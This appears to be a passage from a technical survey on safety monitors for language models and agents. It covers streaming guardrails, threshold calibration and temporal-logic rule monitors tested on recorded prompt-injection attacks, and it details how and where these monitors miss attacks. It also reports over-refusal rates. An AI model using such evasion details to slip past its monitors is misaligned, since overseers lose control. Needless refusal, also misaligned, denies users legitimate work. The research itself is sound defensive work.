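2. The monitor checks one action at a time, against the effects that have actually occurred. Suppose an agent may spend at most $100 and makes two payments of $60 at once. If the monitor checks both before either goes through, it finds that nothing has been spent and permits both.
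3. For every action that would break the rule, a monitor whose answer the system must await gives a rejection. This fails if the monitor never receives the event, if the labeller misreads it, or if the monitor runs asynchronously.
4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor always blocks the action. This fails if the system releases output after a timeout, or if the software at that point can only observe. A notice from LangGraph that a step has finished, for instance, comes too late to block the step.

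The proof goes through the effects one by one. At the start there are no effects, and this obeys the rule. A blocked action adds no effect, and the monitor releases an action only if the effects would still obey the rule with that action included. The result doesn't cover a monitor that replaces one action with another, unless someone also checks the replacement.

Ferrando tested whether two monitors that read different information can control the same agent together. The test used seven scripted sequences with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. One monitor, built with Reelay, checked that repairs to a system had a recent approval and a recent backup, and that no report carried the label "secret". The other read the text of each report and its destination.

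With both monitors off, all six unsafe calls went through. Each monitor alone let two of them through, and together they stopped all six. No safe call was lost in any of these runs.

Reelay alone missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report that the application had labelled as harmless. The report monitor caught the mislabelled report because it read the text itself, though it recognised only one fixed string as a secret. On its own, the report monitor missed two repairs, one with no approval and one with an approval that was too old. The experiment shows that two different monitors can control the same agent, but it does not measure how often they would stop a real agent, because the scripts contained no language model.

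Holding a tool call until the monitors returned a verdict added little time. A guarded call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These monitors returned their verdicts immediately, so the figures measure only the surrounding software. If a monitor runs a classifier or a language model on each call, that computation will cause most of the delay.

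## How well do learned monitors judge text as it is generated?

The monitors described so far check rules written as a formula, a grammar or a set of equations. Nobody has written such a rule for "harmful", so developers use a *streaming guardrail*, a classifier that learns from labelled examples and judges a model's text while the model is still generating it. The classifier replaces the labeller and most of the formula, and often reduces the state machine to a threshold or a counter.

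Without a formula, nobody can prove that a prefix is bad. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that contains the phrase "how to overdose". The reply may go on to give instructions or explain how to prevent an overdose, and a streaming guardrail has to predict which. Researchers can measure its accuracy only against labels from people or other models.

Most of these papers report an *F1 score*, which combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the monitor flags. The score is high only if both are high.

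### Re-reading the text or keeping a cache

The simplest design is a separate guard model that reads the prompt and the reply so far. It works with any generator, including one the developer can reach only over the internet. The developer has to decide how often the guard runs and whether it saves its computation between runs.

Suppose the reply has 2,000 tokens and the guard runs after every 25. If it starts over each time, it reads 25 tokens, then 50, then 75, up to 2,000, for a total of 81,000. If it keeps a *cache* of its intermediate results for the tokens it has already read, it reads each token once.

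| Guard runs after every | Runs | Tokens read without a cache | Tokens read with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | 2,000 | 2,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 tokens | 200 | 201,000 | 2,000 |
| 25 tokens | 80 | 81,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The cache takes up memory instead. A guard with 36 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 147 KB per token, or 295 MB for the whole reply. Each new token also takes slightly longer to process than the one before, because the guard compares it with everything in the cache. A guard that re-reads the text needs this memory only during a check, so a server can use it for other conversations in between.

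Neither version is a bounded-state monitor unless something limits the length of the reply. A guard that reads only the latest 200 tokens has bounded state, but it misses harm that is apparent only when those tokens are read with earlier text.

### Reading the internal states of a model

The generator has already processed every token of its own reply. An *activation monitor* makes use of this work by reading activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, a paper from Alibaba, attach a small network to one of the generator's layers. For each new token, this network compresses the activations and updates a memory of fixed size:

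`new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate`

The candidate combines the new token with selected parts of the old memory. The network also computes a separate value z, between 0 and 1, for each number in the memory. A large z lets strong evidence overwrite the memory quickly, and a small z preserves the memory when the new token provides little information about risk. Kelp then extrapolates slightly in the direction of the latest change and converts the result into a risk score. It summarises the user's prompt only once, to set the initial memory.

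Kelp's own state is bounded, but Kelp depends on the generator's cache, which grows with the reply. The added network has 20 million parameters. In the developers' measurement, it increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, an increase of about 0.4 milliseconds per token. Using Kelp requires access to the generator's activations.

*NExT-Guard* uses the activations of a guard instead of the generator's. The guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, normally judges complete replies, but Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that its activations must already contain signs of risk at individual tokens. They extract these signs with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics.

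To find the relevant features, Fang and colleagues run safe and unsafe conversations through the guard and record the highest value each feature reaches in each conversation. They then score every feature by

`(average in unsafe − average in safe) / (spread in unsafe + spread in safe)`

where the spread is the standard deviation. They typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. During generation, the monitor adds up the values of these features at the current token, weighted by their scores, and stops the reply if the sum exceeds a threshold.

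This method needs labels for whole conversations but not for individual tokens. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because public autoencoders exist for many models, although they describe training one for their main experiments. Performance depends heavily on the layer, with features from layer 18 giving F1 scores about 20 points higher than those from layer 9.

### Learning to judge an unfinished reply

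A monitor that judges complete replies well may do badly on unfinished ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes to classify complete replies, then ran them after every token. The false alarm rate rose from 2% to 21% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 7% to 37% for the one with 7 billion. Running after every token gave the models many more chances to raise a false alarm, on text unlike anything in their training data.

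To close this gap, Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from labels for individual tokens. Its training data, FineHarm, consists of about 29,000 prompts with replies. Two automatic ways of labelling tokens gave poor results, so the researchers used a cruder method, in which a language model labels each sentence and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. For example, "water" would be labelled harmful in the sentence "Pour the water into the bottle", taken from a set of harmful instructions.

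A second component, needed only during training, judges the complete reply. Training penalizes the monitor if this component finds the reply harmful but no token gets a high score. The penalty is meant to make the token scores reflect how the reply is likely to continue. Without it, the average F1 score of the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor fell from 97.9 to 92.5.

The monitor uses a *delay-k* rule, which stops the reply once k tokens have scored above a threshold and requires a counter with k + 1 values. With a larger k, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from 99% to 91%. The models trained only on complete replies also used a delay-k rule when they ran after every token, so the rule alone did not fix their false alarms.

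On FineHarm, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor flagged 98% of harmful replies and 2% of benign ones. Its F1 score was 0.3 points below that of the same-sized model reading complete replies. Li and colleagues report that their monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of these replies within the first 30% of their tokens. The monitor has to read benign replies to the end.

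The early stops are probably partly due to the data. In FineHarm's harmful replies, nearly half of the sentences are harmful and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly, so a monitor soon reaches some. A long answer that is harmless except for one dangerous paragraph near the end would be a harder test.

The delay-k rule also has a weakness on long replies because it never discards a flag. The table shows what happens if a monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless token, independently of the others.

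| Length of a harmless reply | Stopped with k = 1 | Stopped with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 39% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 tokens | 86% | 5% |
| 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 97% |

A k that works for chat messages would therefore stop almost every long report. Counting only the flags among the latest few hundred tokens would reduce the problem but would need some extra memory for the window.

Kelp is trained without token labels. Its training data show only whether a complete reply is harmful, so it relies on an assumption about when harm appears in a reply. Training treats the first ten tokens as benign, gives the last ten the label of the whole reply, and penalizes scores that jump around or fall after rising. The timing assumption made little difference when only the score at the last token counted. On prompts from the WildGuard dataset, F1 was 84 without it and 85 with it. When a single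 flagged token was enough to mark the reply as harmful, as in live use, F1 was 51 without the assumption and 83 with it.

Li and colleagues tested Kelp on replies that the protected models had written themselves, with labels from another language model, Kimi-K2. They report that Kelp beat the best earlier activation monitor by an average of 15.6 points. Its average lead over RoBERTa, a small classifier from 2019 that reads only the text, is about four points. When they replaced every reply that Kelp flagged with a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. A score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

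### Tokens or sentences?

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, judges every token and comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers often compare new systems with it. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single token carries too little meaning to judge reliably and that checking only the complete reply is too late, so their guard judges the text after every sentence.

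The user sees each sentence only after SentGuard has approved it. While the guard checks one sentence, the generator writes the next into a hidden buffer. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 short chunks, at 36 milliseconds per check. If the generator pauses for every check, the total delay is 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing and each check finishes before the next chunk is complete, only the last check adds a delay. The checks kept up at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, they fell slightly behind and the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

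Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For unsafe replies, they included more partial versions that end near the first unsafe sentence, so that the guard could learn to recognize the transition from safe to unsafe text. The table compares the average results of SentGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model over the five test sets they used.

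| | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe replies detected within two sentences | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| safe replies flagged at some point | 7.4% | 9.3% |

This evidence suggests that the token-level guard reacts too slowly, but Fang and colleagues concluded that such guards react too early. They took 300 replies in which the unsafe part was easy to locate and had people mark the first unsafe token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to stop the reply before that token, while NExT-Guard stopped close to it. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to a reaction to isolated keywords. They present the comparison only as a graph, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

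The two results can both be true because the studies measure time from different points. Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a guard that stops the reply in the first sentence gets full credit for detection, although it may have reacted to a harmless word. Fang and colleagues count the same stop as premature.

A monitor may be right to stop a reply before any harm appears. The Streaming Content Monitor learned to predict whether a reply will turn harmful, and a correct prediction keeps the harmful part from reaching the user. However, the point at which a monitor stops harmful replies doesn't show whether it predicted the harm or reacted to a keyword. A better test would use pairs of replies that begin alike, where one turns harmful and the other stays benign, because a monitor that only reacts to keywords in the opening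 would stop both.

Granularity may not be the main cause of either problem. NExT-Guard also judges single tokens, yet its stops were well timed, so the token labels seem a more likely cause than judging token by token. Much of SentGuard's speed also comes from its training data. When Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete conversations and still ran it after every sentence, the share of unsafe replies it caught within two sentences fell from 89% to 61% on one test set. SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream differ in model, training data and granularity, so comparing them can't show how much judging by sentence contributes.

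### A second check for flagged tokens

Wang and colleagues' FreoStream keeps the token-level guard but adds a second check before stopping a reply. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts in outline how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Most tokens never trigger the slower check. Checking only flagged tokens in this way also works with stronger checkers that need more compute.

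Because the second check can only remove alarms, Wang and colleagues also trained the first guard further to catch more attacks. They tested the system on replies from GPT-4o, with GPT-5 judging whether an attack had succeeded and whether a harmless request had been refused. The table separates the effects of the two changes, starting from Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
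|---|---|---|
| original guard | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| with further training only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| with the second check only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| with both (FreoStream) | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check removed three-quarters of the wrong refusals and let through hardly any additional attacks. This is a large gain for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But the second check may write up to 1,024 tokens while the generator continues. If the software releases text immediately, the user can read the flagged passage before the second check finishes.

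The explanation for the other gain is less convincing. Wang and colleagues say that the further training transfers safety-relevant knowledge from the reasoning examples to the first guard. Each training step adjusts the model along a direction called a gradient. They compute one gradient g from token labels and another from the reasoning examples, then add to g only the part of the second that is parallel to it. That part is c × g for some number c, so the sum is (1 + c) × g. In this formula, the reasoning examples can only rescale the step along g. The improvement may therefore come mostly from extra training on the token labels, which a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream had supplied.

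### Results from competing developers

The developers of one of the competing systems produced every result above, including those for the other systems. Fang and colleagues compared the most systems on the same data. They reported these F1 scores for judging replies on three public test sets.

| System | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
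| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| WildGuard, which reads complete replies | 62.9 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 76.2 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets together, it is slightly behind Qwen3Guard-Stream. Yu and colleagues also tested WildGuard on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Their BeaverTails score, 83.8, is close to the one in the table, but their SafeRLHF score is 92.3, compared with 62.9 in the table. The two teams probably used different samples or converted the dataset's labels into "safe" and "unsafe" differently. Either difference would make the SafeRLHF column a poor basis for ranking the systems.

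The other columns suggest that current streaming guardrails differ only slightly. Scores also depend heavily on the test data. The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor had an F1 score for harmful replies of 97 on FineHarm, which Li and colleagues had split into training and test parts, but at most 83 on these three sets.

### Turning scores into alarms

A classifier produces a score at every step, so a monitor needs a rule for which scores trigger an alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a simple rule that raises an alarm the first time the estimated probability that the reply is safe falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold using safe replies that the classifier did not see in training.

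Suppose a developer has 99 such replies and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. If a of n safe replies would trigger an alarm, the method requires

`(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05`

For n = 99, this allows at most four false alarms. The developer finds the threshold in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on each safe reply and write down the lowest score it gives at any point.
2. Sort these 99 numbers.
3. Set the threshold to the fifth lowest, so that only the four replies below it would trigger an alarm.

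A new safe reply triggers an alarm only if its lowest score is below the threshold, which puts it among the five lowest of 100 replies. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 safe replies, no threshold can meet this limit, even if none of them would trigger an alarm.

Unlike the confidence intervals for fairness, the threshold needs no correction for repeated checks. It already accounts for the lowest score in the whole reply, so the 5% covers all the checks on that reply together.

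The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 replies that the developer might have collected. For 95% of these sets, the actual false alarm rate will be between about 1.6% and 10%. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with high probability. With 99 replies and 95% confidence, it would allow at most one false alarm instead of four, so the monitor would miss more harmful replies.

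The same method can limit the share of harmful replies that the monitor misses. This requires labelled harmful replies and a threshold high enough to catch most of them. With a single threshold, a developer can guarantee a cap on only one of the two error rates and has to accept the other, whatever it is.

### Sequential tests

A fixed threshold ignores the history of the scores. Three mediocre scores in a row may be stronger evidence than one bad score, but they trigger no alarm if each is above the threshold. *Sequential tests* add up the evidence. Schirmer and colleagues compared their rule with one such method, the e-valuator by Sadhuka and colleagues. After every step, it computes the ratio

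`M = probability of these scores if the reply is bad / probability of these scores if the reply is good`

For good replies, M averages 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm when M reaches 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however long the reply is.

In practice, nobody knows these two probabilities, so the method trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate their ratio. The guarantee holds only as far as the estimates are accurate. A second version of the e-valuator uses held-out good replies to set the alarm level, instead of fixing it at 20.

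Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitors on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, counting a solution as "bad" if its final answer was wrong. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each step.

The e-valuator with the fixed alarm level caught the most wrong solutions when the permitted false alarm rate was low. But on Mistral's solutions, its false alarm rate exceeded the limit when that limit was 5% or 10%. The other e-valuator stayed within the limits and caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter threshold rule. Both e-valuators raised their alarms much later than the threshold rules, which flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. That average includes only the solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches harder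 cases late will look slower.

On harmful text, the quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. On FineHarm, the monitors used scores from a version of the Streaming Content Monitor trained on the same dataset, and they caught nearly all harmful replies. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, the monitors used scores from Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard, and none caught more than 80%.

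A score that takes less computation is much less accurate. Schirmer and colleagues scored each step of Mistral's solutions by its lowest token probability, since a very low probability may be a sign that the generator was uncertain. This requires practically no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, it caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the separate scoring model caught more than 90%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have caught 30%.

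### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that replies in live use resemble those in the calibration set, so that a new safe reply could just as well have been one of the 99. Several ordinary changes break this assumption.

A monitor's false alarm rate can rise if replies become longer, because each reply is checked more times. If a threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate on replies with 20 checks, and the checks are independent and equally likely to raise a false alarm, the rate for replies with 200 checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer can avoid this increase by calibrating the threshold separately for different reply lengths.

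The topics may change too. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream caused wrong refusals for 15% of the harmless requests in one test set and 50% in another, with the same generator. Designers of such sets choose requests that sound dangerous, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer errors. But a hospital or a security company might receive many such requests, and a threshold calibrated on everyday conversations would then cause far more false alarms than the limit allows.

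Replacing the generator can also affect an activation monitor, even if the new model writes similar text, because the new model's activations may have a different structure. Li and colleagues trained Kelp on replies from one model and tested it on another. When they tested it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, training on replies from the 14-billion-parameter version worked almost as well as training on the smaller model's own replies. Training on replies from a Llama model worked notably worse, especially when a single flagged token was enough to flag the whole reply. NExT-Guard reads the activations of its own guard model, so a new generator affects it only through the text.

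The limit on false alarms holds under attack because it concerns only safe replies, but it doesn't limit how many harmful replies the monitor misses. A limit on misses does, but only for attacks like those in the calibration set. An attacker who can observe when the monitor intervenes can search for wording that it misses.

Recalibrating the threshold on recent safe replies restores the limit on false alarms but does not make the scores more informative. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the false alarm rate stayed within its limit on both sets of harmful text, but the monitors missed more than a fifth of the harmful conversations in one set. A developer who tracks only false alarms would not notice these misses. Measuring how many harmful replies the monitor misses requires fresh labels for a sample of live traffic, including replies that the monitor did not flag.

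## How well do temporal-logic monitors work on AI agents?

Formal monitors work better on tool calls than on prose because they can check whether an agent logged in before opening an order without judging whether a passage sounds dangerous. Published results still range from perfect compliance to false alarms on almost a third of harmless runs.

### From a tool call to a reaction

Most of these monitors work in four stages. Software between the agent and its tools captures each proposed call and, later, its result. Each then goes through the labeller and the monitor, and the surrounding software acts on the monitor's verdict. It can allow the call, block it, replace it, ask a person, or tell the model what to do before making the call.

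What a rule means depends on what the software records as an event. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) count only the agent's own actions as events. Their software adds a tool's result to the record of the call, so "next" means the agent's next action. If results were separate events, an agent could never obey "after a refund, the next event is a confirmation", because the refund's result would always come next.

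A rule about a tool's result also takes effect later than a rule about a tool call. The monitor can keep a suspicious result from reaching the agent, but the tool has already run by then.

### Rules about the current call and rules about earlier ones

In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. A rule might require the user's confirmation before any deletion. Kekatos and colleagues group AgentSpec with systems that mainly check the current call, though they note that some of its rules take history into account and that a determined rule writer could express more.

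Agent-C has a language for writing rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives the example of a shop assistant that must identify a customer before it opens an order. The rule requires an earlier, successful call that looked up the customer by email. It also requires that the order exists and belongs to that customer, which Agent-C checks in the shop's database because the history of calls may not contain that information.

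While the model writes a call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true, then checks whether the call is allowed. If it isn't, Agent-C goes back and has the model write something else. With an open-weight model, it can replace a single argument. With commercial models, it has to ask for a new call because the providers do not reveal the probabilities of all tokens. Agent-C keeps the inputs, outputs and tool state from every step, so its memory grows with the session.

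The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Agent | Policy followed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models followed the policy 38% of the time on their own, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. With DynaGuard, a guard model that reads the policy as text, they followed it 74% of the time. But in the shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard reduced the share of tasks completed from 26% to 10%, while AgentSpec raised it to 37% and Agent-C to 53%.

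The 100% is roughly what the design guarantees, since Agent-C rejects every call its rules forbid. The completion rates are more informative because they show the agents could still do their work under these restrictions.

An agent can comply fully with a formula and still violate the policy behind it. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it would also permit a refund to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool makes its own check.

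### Contracts between an agent and its environment

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee from the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee may be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends invalid data, the monitor reports a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

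ContrAgent rewrites the formulas after each event and keeps numbers, such as the count of refunds, in separate counters. The work per event does not depend on the length of the trace. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, a typical check took 0.1 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took less than 0.3.

The main live test used SOPBench, in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted and others are forbidden. The table shows the average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

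| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Prompting worked worst on long procedures. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks because it refused too often. With a weaker model, prompting prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still prevented 98%.

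The contracts did less well in a second test, in which Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The benchmark classes all of these runs as unsafe, and the contracts flagged 75% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they flagged only 55%. Catching 55% of the forbidden tasks that the unguarded agent carried out in the live test would have raised prevention from 32% to about 69%, but the contracts raised it to 98%, so the recorded violations were probably of a different kind. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from their library, since correcting the most influential label raised the overall detection rate by only 0.3 points. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

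Xiao and colleagues also used contracts to score finished runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that judges an agent only by the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on which of the benchmark's three areas was tested. When they also required that no attempt break a rule, the share fell to zero in every area. One rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, caused nearly all of the drop. Without it, the shares were 59%, 26% and 19%. A compliance score therefore means little without a breakdown by rule, since a breach of style can count as much as an unauthorised payment.

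### Small labellers against large judges

A developer could also give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to find violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their own method, in which a language model only labels the events and a formal monitor applies the rules. The logs came from agents in three simulated environments: a delivery problem with 20 packages, a cooking game and a set of science experiments. One delivery rule required the agent to deliver package 3 before package 2.

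The monitor combined with even a small labelling model, such as Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, found violations more accurately than the largest models working as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably help, which suggests they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct answers by running the same monitor on perfect labels, so it could lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose points by reporting a violation at the wrong step. In the cooking game, for example, an agent that picks up a knife has to use it within four steps. If it doesn't, an auditor has to report the violation at exactly the fourth step.

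A separate test avoids this problem because models only have to judge whether a complete trace obeys a rule. The traces listed random animals, shapes, colours and numbers. The simple rule required one event to occur and another to follow it. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and with longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The best models remained accurate on this rule at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Adding more rules or more facts per step also lowered accuracy, and more precise wording did not reliably help.

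Newer models may do better on such tests. The tested models also had to answer without tools, but a model that can run code could write and run a small monitor instead.

### Acting on a predicted violation

In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues tried to prevent violations before the agent chose the offending action. At each step, their system generated possible continuations, ran the monitor on them and estimated the risk of a violation within the next three steps. Above a threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

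- It generated five possible outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added a reminder to the prompt, based on what the rewritten formula still required.
- It took the next action from a copy of the model with instructions only to obey the rules.

Each combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these methods, and the agents did about as well on their tasks. However, a developer would have to find out in advance which method works for a particular agent.

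The prediction also requires many extra model calls and can miss rare violations. If the agent has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, five sampled continuations will all look harmless 59% of the time. The samples contain no new input from the environment, so they cannot show how the agent will react to a malicious email it is about to read.

ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, estimates the risk with a learned model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold. Suppose that in past runs, 20% of agents that opened a mailbox went on to open an attachment, and 30% of those then deleted something without approval. The risk is 6% when the agent opens the mailbox and 30% when it opens an attachment. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor intervenes at the attachment, and even if its estimates are well calibrated, 70% of these interventions are unnecessary. The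 estimates are also less reliable if an attacker makes the agent behave unlike the runs from which the model was learned.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues tested whether a few general rules work on agents for which nobody designed them. Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
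- making a payment or other financial commitment;
- sending data to others;
- operating a device or changing its settings.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful action in 347 of 483 attacks, or 71.8%. MonPoly raised the same 347 alarms as three other monitors, including DejaVu and a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The misses therefore came from the rules and labels, not from errors in the monitoring software.

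STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure how often the rules raise false alarms, but AgentDojo also includes harmless runs. In AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks (1,354 of 1,931) and 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). Because there were so few harmless runs, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere between about 22% and 38%. The results varied greatly between the four simulated workplaces.

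| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, legitimate tasks and attacks both involve payments, so the rules flag most of each. Across 22 models, the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of harmless runs.

At these rates, if 10,000 runs included ten successful attacks, the rules would flag about seven of the attacks and more than 2,900 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically. But if attacks were this rare, the false alarms would overwhelm a reviewer, and the rules would save little work.

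### How early the warning came

Kekatos and colleagues also compared the first alarm in each successful attack with the position of the final harmful call.

| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| at that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

Early alarms on AgentDojo typically came one call ahead, and at most 13 calls ahead. Most alarms on STAC came at the last call, because its attacks consist of ordinary steps that become harmful only at the end.

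An inline monitor can still block the harmful call, so on AgentDojo its alarms would come in time for all 70.1% of attacks. With an asynchronous monitor, only the alarms in the 52.4% could help, and a lead of one call gives a person very little time to react. An early alarm also doesn't show that the monitor predicted the attack, since any earlier payment or message without a recorded approval would have triggered it.

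### Why the rules about history became rules about actions

In each AgentDojo recording, the user sends one message stating the task, and then the agent works alone. The user never has a chance to approve a proposed action, so the rules flag every risky action, and a better labeller would not help.

STAC's conversations contain several user messages. A search for words that grant permission found them in 8.1% of the attacks, but in only 0.6% did they appear before the harmful step, when approval could have made a difference. In τ-bench, where agents are instructed to ask first, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the agent changed any data in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. These recordings contain no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

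None of the attack collections records the time of events either, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the monitor handles such a rule correctly, but not how useful the rule would be against real attacks.

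In banking, however, the logs show which accounts had sent or received money before. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that flags only transfers to accounts without such a history. For GPT-4o, the new rule flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44%, and 70% of successful attacks, down from 79%. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless runs, but across all models the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs and added none. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients had a smaller effect.

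The benefit was smaller when all the rules ran together, because a harmless run often triggered another rule. Together, the two improvements lowered the false alarm rate across all four settings from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection stayed at about 69%. More generally, evidence that outsiders can write into the trace is unreliable for monitoring.

### What more specific rules can achieve

Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo recordings with rules tailored to each task. Their monitor blocks an action if its target, such as an account or email address, first appeared in a tool's output and is not a legitimate target for the task. For GPT-4o, the monitor reduced the success rate of the main attack from 47.7% to 11.1% and the share of harmless tasks completed from 72.6% to 71.8%.

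This is much better than the five general rules, but the monitor used information that would rarely be available in practice. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own solutions. In a real deployment, someone would have to list the permitted recipients for each task, or the monitor would have to infer them from the user's request. Xiao and colleagues report an even lower attack rate of 0.8% for rules learned from the recorded attacks, but note that they tested these rules on the same attacks.

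In 82% of the attacks that the tailored rules missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, so no check on tool calls could have stopped them. For example, the agent abandoned its task or put the attacker's text in its reply. The other missed attacks used only targets that were legitimate for the task.

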